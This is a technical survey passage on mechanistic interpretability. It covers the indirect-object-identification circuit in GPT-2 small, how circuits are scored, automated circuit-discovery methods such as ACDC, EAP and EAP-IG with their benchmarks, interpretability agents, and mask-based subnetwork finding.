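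**Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.** The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to S2, but their output encodes the position of S1, so some earlier head must have moved that information to S2. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values found four such heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 back to S1, while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token just after S1, as induction heads typically do.

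Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by raising the logit of B after "A B … A". They rely on a previous-token head, which records at B's position that the previous token was A. At the second A, the induction head attends to the position with that record, which is B's. If heads 5.5 and 6.9 work this way, previous-token heads should influence their keys at the token just after S1. Path patching found two that do, 2.2 and 4.11.

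Wang and colleagues checked these roles outside the task by giving the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Of all 144 heads, 2.2 and 4.11 attended most strongly to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to a token's earlier occurrence, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that occurrence. Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, had similar but less distinct attention patterns in the IOI prompts and influenced the S-inhibition heads' keys. Head 0.10 did not show the duplicate-token pattern on random tokens.

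Another experiment tested whether these heads produce the position signal. Patching in their outputs from prompts with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. With a different name in the same position, the drop was less than 8%. Wang and colleagues admit that they lacked time for some checks, including a check of whether the duplicate-token heads' weights copy position information.

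They also couldn't say exactly what the position signal was. They expected it to be mainly the distance between S1 and S2, since adding text at the start of the prompt made no difference. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reached a different answer using a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that breaks activations into directions, each ideally with one meaning. Three of these directions in layer 5 mattered for the task, and all three seemed to record whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and".

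The paper then tested this without the dictionary, by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with values from other prompts. One set of prompts had new names and extra text at the start and between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against zero ablation. Changing only "and" to "alongside" left 43%. Since the first set changed the distance between S1 and S2, distance can't be the main signal. Wang and colleagues had found the right heads but guessed incorrectly what those heads encode.

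### The backup name movers

Several classes contain heads that do much the same thing, so Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check for others they might have missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. When they repeated path patching with the three heads knocked out, they found that other heads now wrote the right name to the output.

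Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads with effects above 2% that weren't already in another class, and they admit that the cutoff was arbitrary. "Backup name mover" is also a loose label, because the eight behave differently in the undamaged model. Four act much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors the subject, and one attends to S2 and lowers the subject's logit. Part of the recovery came from the negative name movers, which suppressed the right name less than before. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model could compensate for such damage because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

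McDougall and colleagues worked out some of the mechanism behind the recovery. When name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both effects, so the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the recovery.

In a later replication, Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) found that ablating the three name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Their method for finding backups measures each head's ablation effect twice, once in the normal model and once with the name movers removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above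 a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the normal model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking was slightly worse than chance.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant until the name movers fail. They reduced a signal in steps, through zero to its opposite, instead of deleting it outright. A dormant head's response should stay flat and then jump. But of the ten heads in the IOI circuit that their intervention could reach, seven responded linearly and in the opposite direction to the signal. On this account, those heads already pull against the name movers in the normal model, and ablation releases the pull. That fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that name movers constantly lower the backups'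 attention to the name, but it leaves three of the ten heads unexplained.

### Scoring the circuit

The backup heads showed that a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour while omitting parts the model can use. Wang and colleagues therefore scored their circuit on three criteria. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is knocked out. $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with the heads in $K$ also knocked out.

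Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model:

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

Lower is better. The circuit scored 0.46, which is 13% of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.

Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still match after the same damage. For every set of heads $K$ inside the circuit, this incompleteness score should be small:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

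A circuit that includes only one of two interchangeable mechanisms is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is that whole mechanism, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model still works using the other mechanism, so the score is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets $K$, too many to test. Wang and colleagues first tried random sets and whole classes of heads, which gave small scores. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads to maximize the score, and it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Scores this high mean that the circuit omits something the model can use, but the sets mix several classes of heads, so it is hard to tell from them what is missing.

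Minimality asks whether the circuit needs every head. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

Removing $K$ first takes away any backups for $v$. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a score of 0.77. Every head passed, but Wang and colleagues used a low threshold. Two of the backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of the full model's.

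For comparison, they also scored a naive circuit with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46 because lower is better. Leaving out heads can improve the score if the resulting errors cancel. Removing the two negative heads from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, above the model's own, while removing helpful heads lowers it. The completeness tests distinguished the two circuits when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, as the model then did much better than the naive circuit. But on the hardest sets, both circuits did about equally badly.

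Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) point out in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that errors can also cancel across prompts. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest, its faithfulness score is 0, the best possible score.

### Predicting a failure

If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives her something. In the control prompts, the inserted sentence was about John.

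| Prompts | Average logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. This is good evidence that the model detects repeated names, but weaker evidence for the role of particular heads, since the prediction follows from the general algorithm. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

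The algorithm also predicts a bigger failure than Wang and colleagues saw. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have no basis for choosing between John and Mary, but it still ranked the right name higher 76.6% of the time. The researchers noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2 in these prompts, but they didn't investigate further.

### Testing a whole set of paths

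Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure the effect of one sender at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to test a complete hypothesis, which consists of a list of the paths that matter and the claim that no others do.

Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. The input $x$ reaches the output by four paths, and the formula for the network can give each path its own copy:

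$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

When all four copies are the same, this is the ordinary network. To test the claim that $f_1$ doesn't use the output of $f_0$, the researcher replaces only $x_3$ with a counterfactual input. If the claim is right, the output won't change. Knocking out $f_0$ entirely would be the wrong test, because it would also remove the direct contribution $f_0(x_1)$.

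Any number of unimportant paths can receive the counterfactual together. If $G(x_r)$ is the network's output on the original input, $G(x_c)$ its output on the counterfactual, and $G_H(x_r,x_c)$ the output with only the unimportant paths changed, the score is

$$\text{proportion explained}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\,G_H(x_r,x_c)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\,G(x_c)\big)\big]}$$

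where $\delta$ measures how different two outputs are. Because it does so for each input before averaging, errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. It had one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They measured $\delta$ as the change in the model's loss on the actual next token of ordinary web text. A score of 0% meant the hypothesis did no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant.

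They began with the textbook account, in which the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and their keys depend only on the previous-token head. This account explained 28.2% of the effect. Tested separately, the claims about values, queries and keys scored 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3%, so all three were incomplete.

One possible reason is that the induction heads could be reading a transformed copy of the current token. Attention patterns showed that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they pass on such a copy. Adding those paths raised the score to 48.6%. The claim about keys had barely improved, which suggested that tokens further back also matter. The induction heads might be matching two or three tokens instead of one, completing "A1 A2 B … A1 A2" with B. Allowing for three recent tokens raised the score to 55.2%.

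To find the rest, they looked at which words the simplified model predicted worse than the original. Many were names that had appeared earlier in the text. The long-matching hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on uncommon tokens that had occurred before. They concluded that one of the two heads also does what they called parroting, which raises the logits of certain earlier words, such as proper nouns, whether or not the words before them match. Adding the paths for parroting raised the score to 73.5%.

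A higher score means little unless the hypothesis stays reasonably small, because a hypothesis that marks every path as important scores 100% by definition. The score also measures whether the chosen paths are sufficient for the behaviour, not whether they are complete. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, any set containing a majority scores perfectly, even though the model uses them all. The method tests only where information flows, whereas causal scrubbing also tries to test what each head computes from it.

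A person had to make each refinement by looking at attention patterns and guessing what was missing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a cruder method on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", where the model should continue with a larger number. They ranked the heads by how much patching each one changed the output, then added them to the hypothesis in that order. Two heads recovered 72.8% of the effect, and eight recovered 98.0%.

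## Searching for a circuit automatically

Tracing the IOI circuit by hand took many rounds of patching, and after each one a person had to decide what to test next. Researchers have since automated much of this search. A search algorithm takes a computational graph, a metric, and a set of prompts with counterfactuals, and returns a subgraph. Researchers still have to work out what the parts of that subgraph do.

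Testing every possible circuit is infeasible. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so the number of possible sets of edges has 9,781 digits. Cleverer exact methods probably won't help much either. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the search are intractable even for multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. Many remain intractable when an approximate answer is enough, though some more modest questions about circuits are tractable. These results describe the worst case, and trained language models may be easier. Still, the practical methods are all heuristics, and none guarantees the smallest circuit.

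### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works backwards from the output as a human researcher would:

```
H = full graph G
for each node v, from output to input:
    for each edge w -> v, later-layer w first:
        H_new = H without the edge w -> v
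        if KL(G, H_new) - KL(G, H) < threshold:
            H = H_new
return H
```

Here KL(G, H) is the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the subgraph H, with every removed edge carrying its value from the counterfactual prompt. If KL is 0.200 and the threshold is 0.01, ACDC removes an edge that would raise KL to 0.205 but keeps one that would raise it to 0.230. Edges removed earlier stay removed during later tests. The threshold limits how much each removal can raise KL but not the total increase, so a hundred removals could together raise it by almost 1.

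The best-known result is on Greater-Than, the date task from earlier sections. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already traced its circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. Early components identify the start year, attention heads in the middle layers pass this information on, and late MLPs raise the probabilities of later years. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

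ACDC recovered only about a quarter of the hand-found circuit, which has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version. The 68-edge run also used the probability difference as its metric instead of KL, with a threshold of 0.01585. To compare metrics across thresholds, Conmy and colleagues plotted the share of hand-found edges that ACDC recovered against the share of other edges that it wrongly kept. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random guessing. On Greater-Than, ACDC scored 0.85 with KL but only 0.46 with the probability difference, so the well-known 68-edge run was a good result from a metric that did poorly across thresholds.

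On IOI, one ACDC run took eight minutes on a single GPU and returned nine heads, all of them in the hand-found circuit. It missed the negative name movers. With the logit difference as its metric, ACDC didn't find these heads at any threshold, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, along with many heads outside the hand-found circuit.

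Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on models whose circuits they knew in advance. They used two models made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes what share of the letters so far are "x", and the other reverses a list. ACDC's AUC was 0.68 on the first and 0.20 on the second when removed edges carried counterfactual activations, and 1.00 on both when removed edges carried zeros. Miller and colleagues found that the reference circuit for the first program assumed zeros, so the 0.68 doesn't mean that the search malfunctioned.

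ACDC fails outright when one component can back up another. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which an MLP outputs 1 if either of two heads does. ACDC removes the first head it tests, since the other is enough, and then has to keep the second. The order of testing alone determines which head ends up in the circuit.

### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

ACDC must rerun the model for each edge it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids this with edge attribution patching (EAP), which builds on an earlier approximation by Neel Nanda.

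Consider the edge from component $u$ to component $v$. Let $z_u$ be the output of $u$ on the original prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the counterfactual. Patching the edge changes the input of $v$ by $z'_u-z_u$. If the metric $m$ responds roughly linearly to this change, then

$$m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{original}}\;\approx\;(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v m$$

where $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient: how fast the metric changes as each number in the input of $v$ changes. Suppose that input has two numbers, patching changes them by 0.5 and −1.0, and the gradients are 2.0 and 0.3. The estimated effect is 0.5 × 2.0 − 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.7.

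To score all the edges for one pair of prompts:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run the original prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, to get the gradient at every component's input.
4. For each edge, multiply the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

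All edges into the same input share one gradient, and all edges out of a component share one change in output. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate scores for 32,491 edges. The researcher averages each edge's score over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges by the absolute value of the average and keeps the top $k$.

EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric. When the model runs unpatched, KL is 0, its minimum, so its gradient is zero and every edge would score 0.

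Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits had already been found by hand, and EAP had the higher AUC on two. This surprised them because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC performs. On a task about completing Python documentation, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were typically about twice the true size. EAP can tolerate such errors because it only needs to rank the important edges above the rest. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which did better than EAP alone on the Python task.

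### Where the linear estimate breaks

A gradient describes only very small changes, while patching often makes large ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, wrote the error for a single component as

$$E=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta+\Phi(\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, which describes how the gradient itself changes, and $\Phi$ collects the smaller remaining terms. Earlier fixes had looked for the problem in the patched component's own nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after it. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

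One way to find unreliable estimates is to divide the size of the first error term by the size of the estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, had a ratio of 1.32. It ranked 7th by true patching effect but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Across Pythia-410M, flagging every ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

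Zhang and Wang also add the first error term back to correct the estimate, either once or in several small steps. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
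| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction barely helps on factual recall, and on Pythia-410M a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. It also needs a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, whereas patching that component directly takes one forward pass. Direct patching looks better for a short list of suspicious heads.

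### EAP-IG: averaging gradients along a path

EAP can miss an important edge if the metric is flat at the original prompt. Suppose an activation is 0 on the counterfactual and 3 on the original, and the metric equals the activation up to 1 but stays at 1 for anything higher. Patching in the counterfactual value lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so EAP estimates no effect.

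Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this with integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' token vectors in several proportions and averages the gradients over the blends:

$$\text{score}(u,v)=(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_v m\!\left(x'+\tfrac{k}{n}(x-x')\right)$$

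Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the original and counterfactual prompts, and $n$ is the number of steps. If the activation in the example rises evenly along this path, five steps put it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradients there are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2. Multiplying this average by the change of −3 gives −0.6, much closer to the true effect of −1. Five steps were enough in practice, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because KL's gradient isn't zero at the blended inputs.

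Hanna and colleagues also changed how they select edges for the circuit. Taking the $k$ highest-scoring edges can include edges out of a head that receives no input from the rest of the circuit. Their greedy search starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. They then delete any component with no incoming or no outgoing edges.

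On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Their faithfulness was about 0.1 higher on Greater-Than at small circuit sizes and at least 0.2 higher on naming a capital's country. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the circuit needs to work. On IOI with the logit difference as the metric, though, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

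Oddly, EAP ranked the full list of edges more accurately than EAP-IG, whose estimates weren't consistently closer to the true patching effects. But EAP-IG did better on roughly the top 50 edges. Most of the other edges hardly matter to the task, so their order makes little difference.

EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step equal weight in its average, even if the activation changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. CEAP, a method by Wu and colleagues, instead multiplies each gradient by the activation's change over that step. Its circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, and they varied no more, and often less, between samples of prompts.

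EAP-IG takes little enough compute to run on models much larger than GPT-2 small. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used it to study how models choose between living and non-living endings for prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". For 85% faithfulness, 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B was enough. GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B required between 7% and 13%, which is a lot of edges for a person to interpret.

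### How researchers score search methods

A circuit found by hand is a convenient reference for judging a search, but it can be wrong. In the Python documentation task, a four-layer model has to name the next argument of a function. The original researchers had no software for testing single edges, so they partly guessed the 37 edges in the reference circuit. Conmy and colleagues later ran that circuit and found a mean logit difference of −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model. The negative value means that the reference circuit, on average, gives a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one, so a search that matched it perfectly would return a circuit that fails the task. One ACDC run found a 98-edge circuit with a mean logit difference of 0.32.

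Overlap also doesn't predict faithfulness well unless it is very high or very low. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. Of all the components in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

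When a model is built to contain a known circuit, there is no doubt about which circuit a search method should find. Tracr compiles such models, but their weights look unlike anything training produces. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) instead trains transformers to implement a chosen circuit, which gives them more realistic weights. Mueller and colleagues trained a model of this kind on IOI for their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), and they use AUC to score how well search methods identify the edges in its circuit.

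For ordinary models, MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \left|1-f(C_k)\right|dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well, even if they outperform the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size match the model. A method can therefore raise its CPR but worsen its CMD by leaving out components that push the model away from the right answer.

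In a 2025 shared task built on MIB, three teams entered eight search methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results. This selection covers the InterpBench-style model and two tasks in Qwen-2.5 0.5B:

| Method | Known circuit, AUC | IOI, CMD | Multiple choice, CMD | IOI, CPR | Multiple choice, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.73 | – | – |
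| EAP | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Hybrid ensemble | – | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Stable-edge selection | – | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid ensemble had the strongest CPR scores overall. It averages the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask (a set of on/off switches trained by gradient descent). Nikankin and colleagues' stable-edge selection had especially strong CMD scores. It recomputes EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts, drops edges whose effect keeps changing sign, then chooses the circuit by integer programming. Neither method is best for every task and model. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1 8B, stable-edge selection had a worse CMD (0.45) than plain EAP (0.09). A third entry, which scores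 whole paths instead of edges, tied for the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small at 0.02 but got 0.57 in Qwen.

The best method depends on which score is used. Blending inputs improves EAP's CMD on IOI from 0.15 to 0.02, but makes it slightly worse at recovering the known circuit. CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, because sizes below 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the integral. If a method's circuits had zero faithfulness at sizes up to 1% and perfect faithfulness from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.015. For anyone who wants a circuit small enough to read, the difference between a CMD of 0.01 and one of 0.03 is hard to interpret without the faithfulness at each size.

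### A learned search policy

All these methods start from scratch on each new task. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) tried to learn the search with reinforcement learning. For each behaviour in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG first selects 3,000 candidate edges. A neural network, the policy, then removes up to 30 edges at a time, or all the remaining edges leaving one component, until it selects a stop action. Training rewards the policy for making the circuit smaller and penalises it heavily if faithfulness falls below a target.

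Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours: four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation. The frozen policy then found circuits for seven new behaviours. Where earlier studies had named the important components, these circuits contained most or all of them. Faithfulness on four of the seven was between 0.83 and 0.87, so Khadka also gave the policy a short round of extra training on each new behaviour. The table compares circuit sizes at a faithfulness of at least 0.9, with the number of forward passes in brackets:

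| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 edges (4,383) | 100 edges | 464 edges (2,529) |
| IOI | 211 edges (11,918) | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges (2,528) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 edges (7,682) | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 edges (2,446) |
| Multiple choice | 217 edges (9,599) | 2,000 edges | 700 edges (2,551) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of ten behaviours, and EAP-IG used by far the least compute. Khadka says the policy does not beat ACDC on circuit size or EAP-IG on compute. Training the policy also took about 600,000 forward passes. ACDC averaged about 8,300 passes per behaviour, so the frozen policy would have to handle roughly 100 new behaviours before its total, including training, matched ACDC's. With the extra training, the policy used about 40,000 passes per behaviour, so its total would always exceed ACDC's. The experiment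 does show that some skill at pruning carries over between tasks, because policies trained from scratch on a single behaviour mostly kept larger circuits, even though they trained for more than twice as long as the extra training.

### Language-model agents

Search algorithms don't determine what each component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 language model, to work this out. The agent receives a known circuit and 20 prompts, and studies one component at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses new experiments. It can patch activations, look at where a head attends, and use the "logit lens", which converts a model's intermediate state into scores for words. Claude then groups the components by function.

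Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuits and had GPT-5 judge whether the agent's descriptions matched the human ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a single call to Claude with a fixed set of experimental results. This could mean that the extra experiments didn't help, or that they helped in ways that comparing final answers doesn't measure.

Another explanation is that Claude already knew some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it listed the classes of heads, their roles and their exact positions. The list was nearly right, but it included two extra duplicate-token heads, 1.4 and 2.2. During the analysis, Claude never said that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, although the single-call version used one of them when it described head 9.9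 as a "name mover".

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so Claude wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that Claude filled the gaps from memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

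The published answers can also be wrong. An earlier study labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so heads in the same group should be more interchangeable than heads in different groups. They score groupings from −1 to 1, where higher is better. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the human grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. The test can show that a grouping is poor, but not whether the agent has described a group's function correctly.

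## Isolating a subnetwork by learning a mask

While ACDC and EAP judge each edge separately, researchers can also use training to choose all the parts of a subgraph together. They freeze the network's weights and attach a switch to each weight, neuron or edge. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, then adjusts only the switches, turning off as many as possible while preserving the behaviour. The resulting set of on/off values is a mask, and the parts left on form the subnetwork.

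### Training the switches

Let $w$ be the network's $d$ frozen weights and $m$ a mask with a 0 or 1 for each. Training looks for

$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^d}\; L(w\odot m)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i$$

Here $w\odot m$ multiplies each weight by its switch, $L$ is the loss of the masked network, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each switch left open. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, closing a switch is worthwhile if doing so raises the loss by 0.005, but not if it raises the loss by 0.02. The loss can measure errors on the task or differences from the full model's output. Measuring task errors rewards a subnetwork for doing the task well, even if it does so differently from the full model.

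Gradient descent makes small adjustments, so it can't directly train a switch that has only two settings. Researchers therefore let the switches take intermediate values during training. The "hard concrete" method draws each switch's value at random between 0 and 1 from a distribution that training can shift. It then stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1 and clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and is clipped to 1, while a draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Many switches are therefore exactly 0 or 1 even during training.

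Continuous sparsification deterministically sets each switch to $\sigma(\beta s)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $s$ is the trained number and $\beta$ grows during training. For $s=0.05$, the switch is 0.51 when $\beta$ is 1 and above 0.9999 when $\beta$ is 200. A third method sets each switch to exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the switch followed a smooth curve.

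At the end, a threshold sets any remaining intermediate values to 0 or 1. Otherwise, a switch at 0.5 would halve a weight instead of keeping or removing it, and a network with rescaled weights may compute something the original network does not.

### Looking for separate modules

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used masks to test whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse weights when a function occurs twice. They trained small networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Then they froze the weights and trained one mask on addition and another on multiplication.

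The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When a feedforward network kept only its addition weights, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

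To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute both $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One addition module could in principle serve both. But with only the weights from the $a+b$ mask, a feedforward network got 100% of the $a+b$ sums right and 1% of the $c+d$ sums, which is chance. With those weights removed and all others kept, it scored 20% and 94%. The recurrent network separated the two more cleanly, scoring 2% and 100%. The networks had therefore learned addition twice, once for each sum. Across both experiments, weight sharing depended more on whether two functions had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same function.

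Csordás and colleagues also studied networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves. After training a network on all the commands, they trained a mask on data where "jump" appeared only by itself. The resulting subnetwork did much worse on combinations with "jump", and in the recurrent network the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move. They concluded that the network had learned separate patterns instead of general rules. This doesn't quite follow, because the sparsity penalty would also remove parts of a general rule that aren't needed for "jump" alone.

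Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for modules within a single task. They trained image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In one version, three pictures followed the rule that one shape is inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke the rule. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately or learn the combination as a single template. They trained a mask to find the subnetwork for "inside", then tested it on sets where the odd picture broke only one half of the rule. If the network has a separate module for "inside", the subnetwork should do better when the odd picture breaks the "inside" half than when it breaks the "touching" half, and the network without those weights should show the opposite pattern.

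They found this pattern in many of their image networks and in BERT-Small, a small language model tested on grammatical agreement. Results were mixed in image networks that checked contact and the number of shapes, where contact seemed to have its own small module while number was spread more widely. Pretraining made the modules more consistent in the language model but had no clear benefit for images.

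### Finding what a model encodes

A powerful probe may learn a task on its own instead of reading the answer from a model's activations, so its success is weak evidence about the model. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) replaced most of the probe with a mask. They used the mask to look for a subnetwork of the language model BERT that could label parts of speech, find the grammatical links between words, or recognise names. They added only a simple output classifier for each task.

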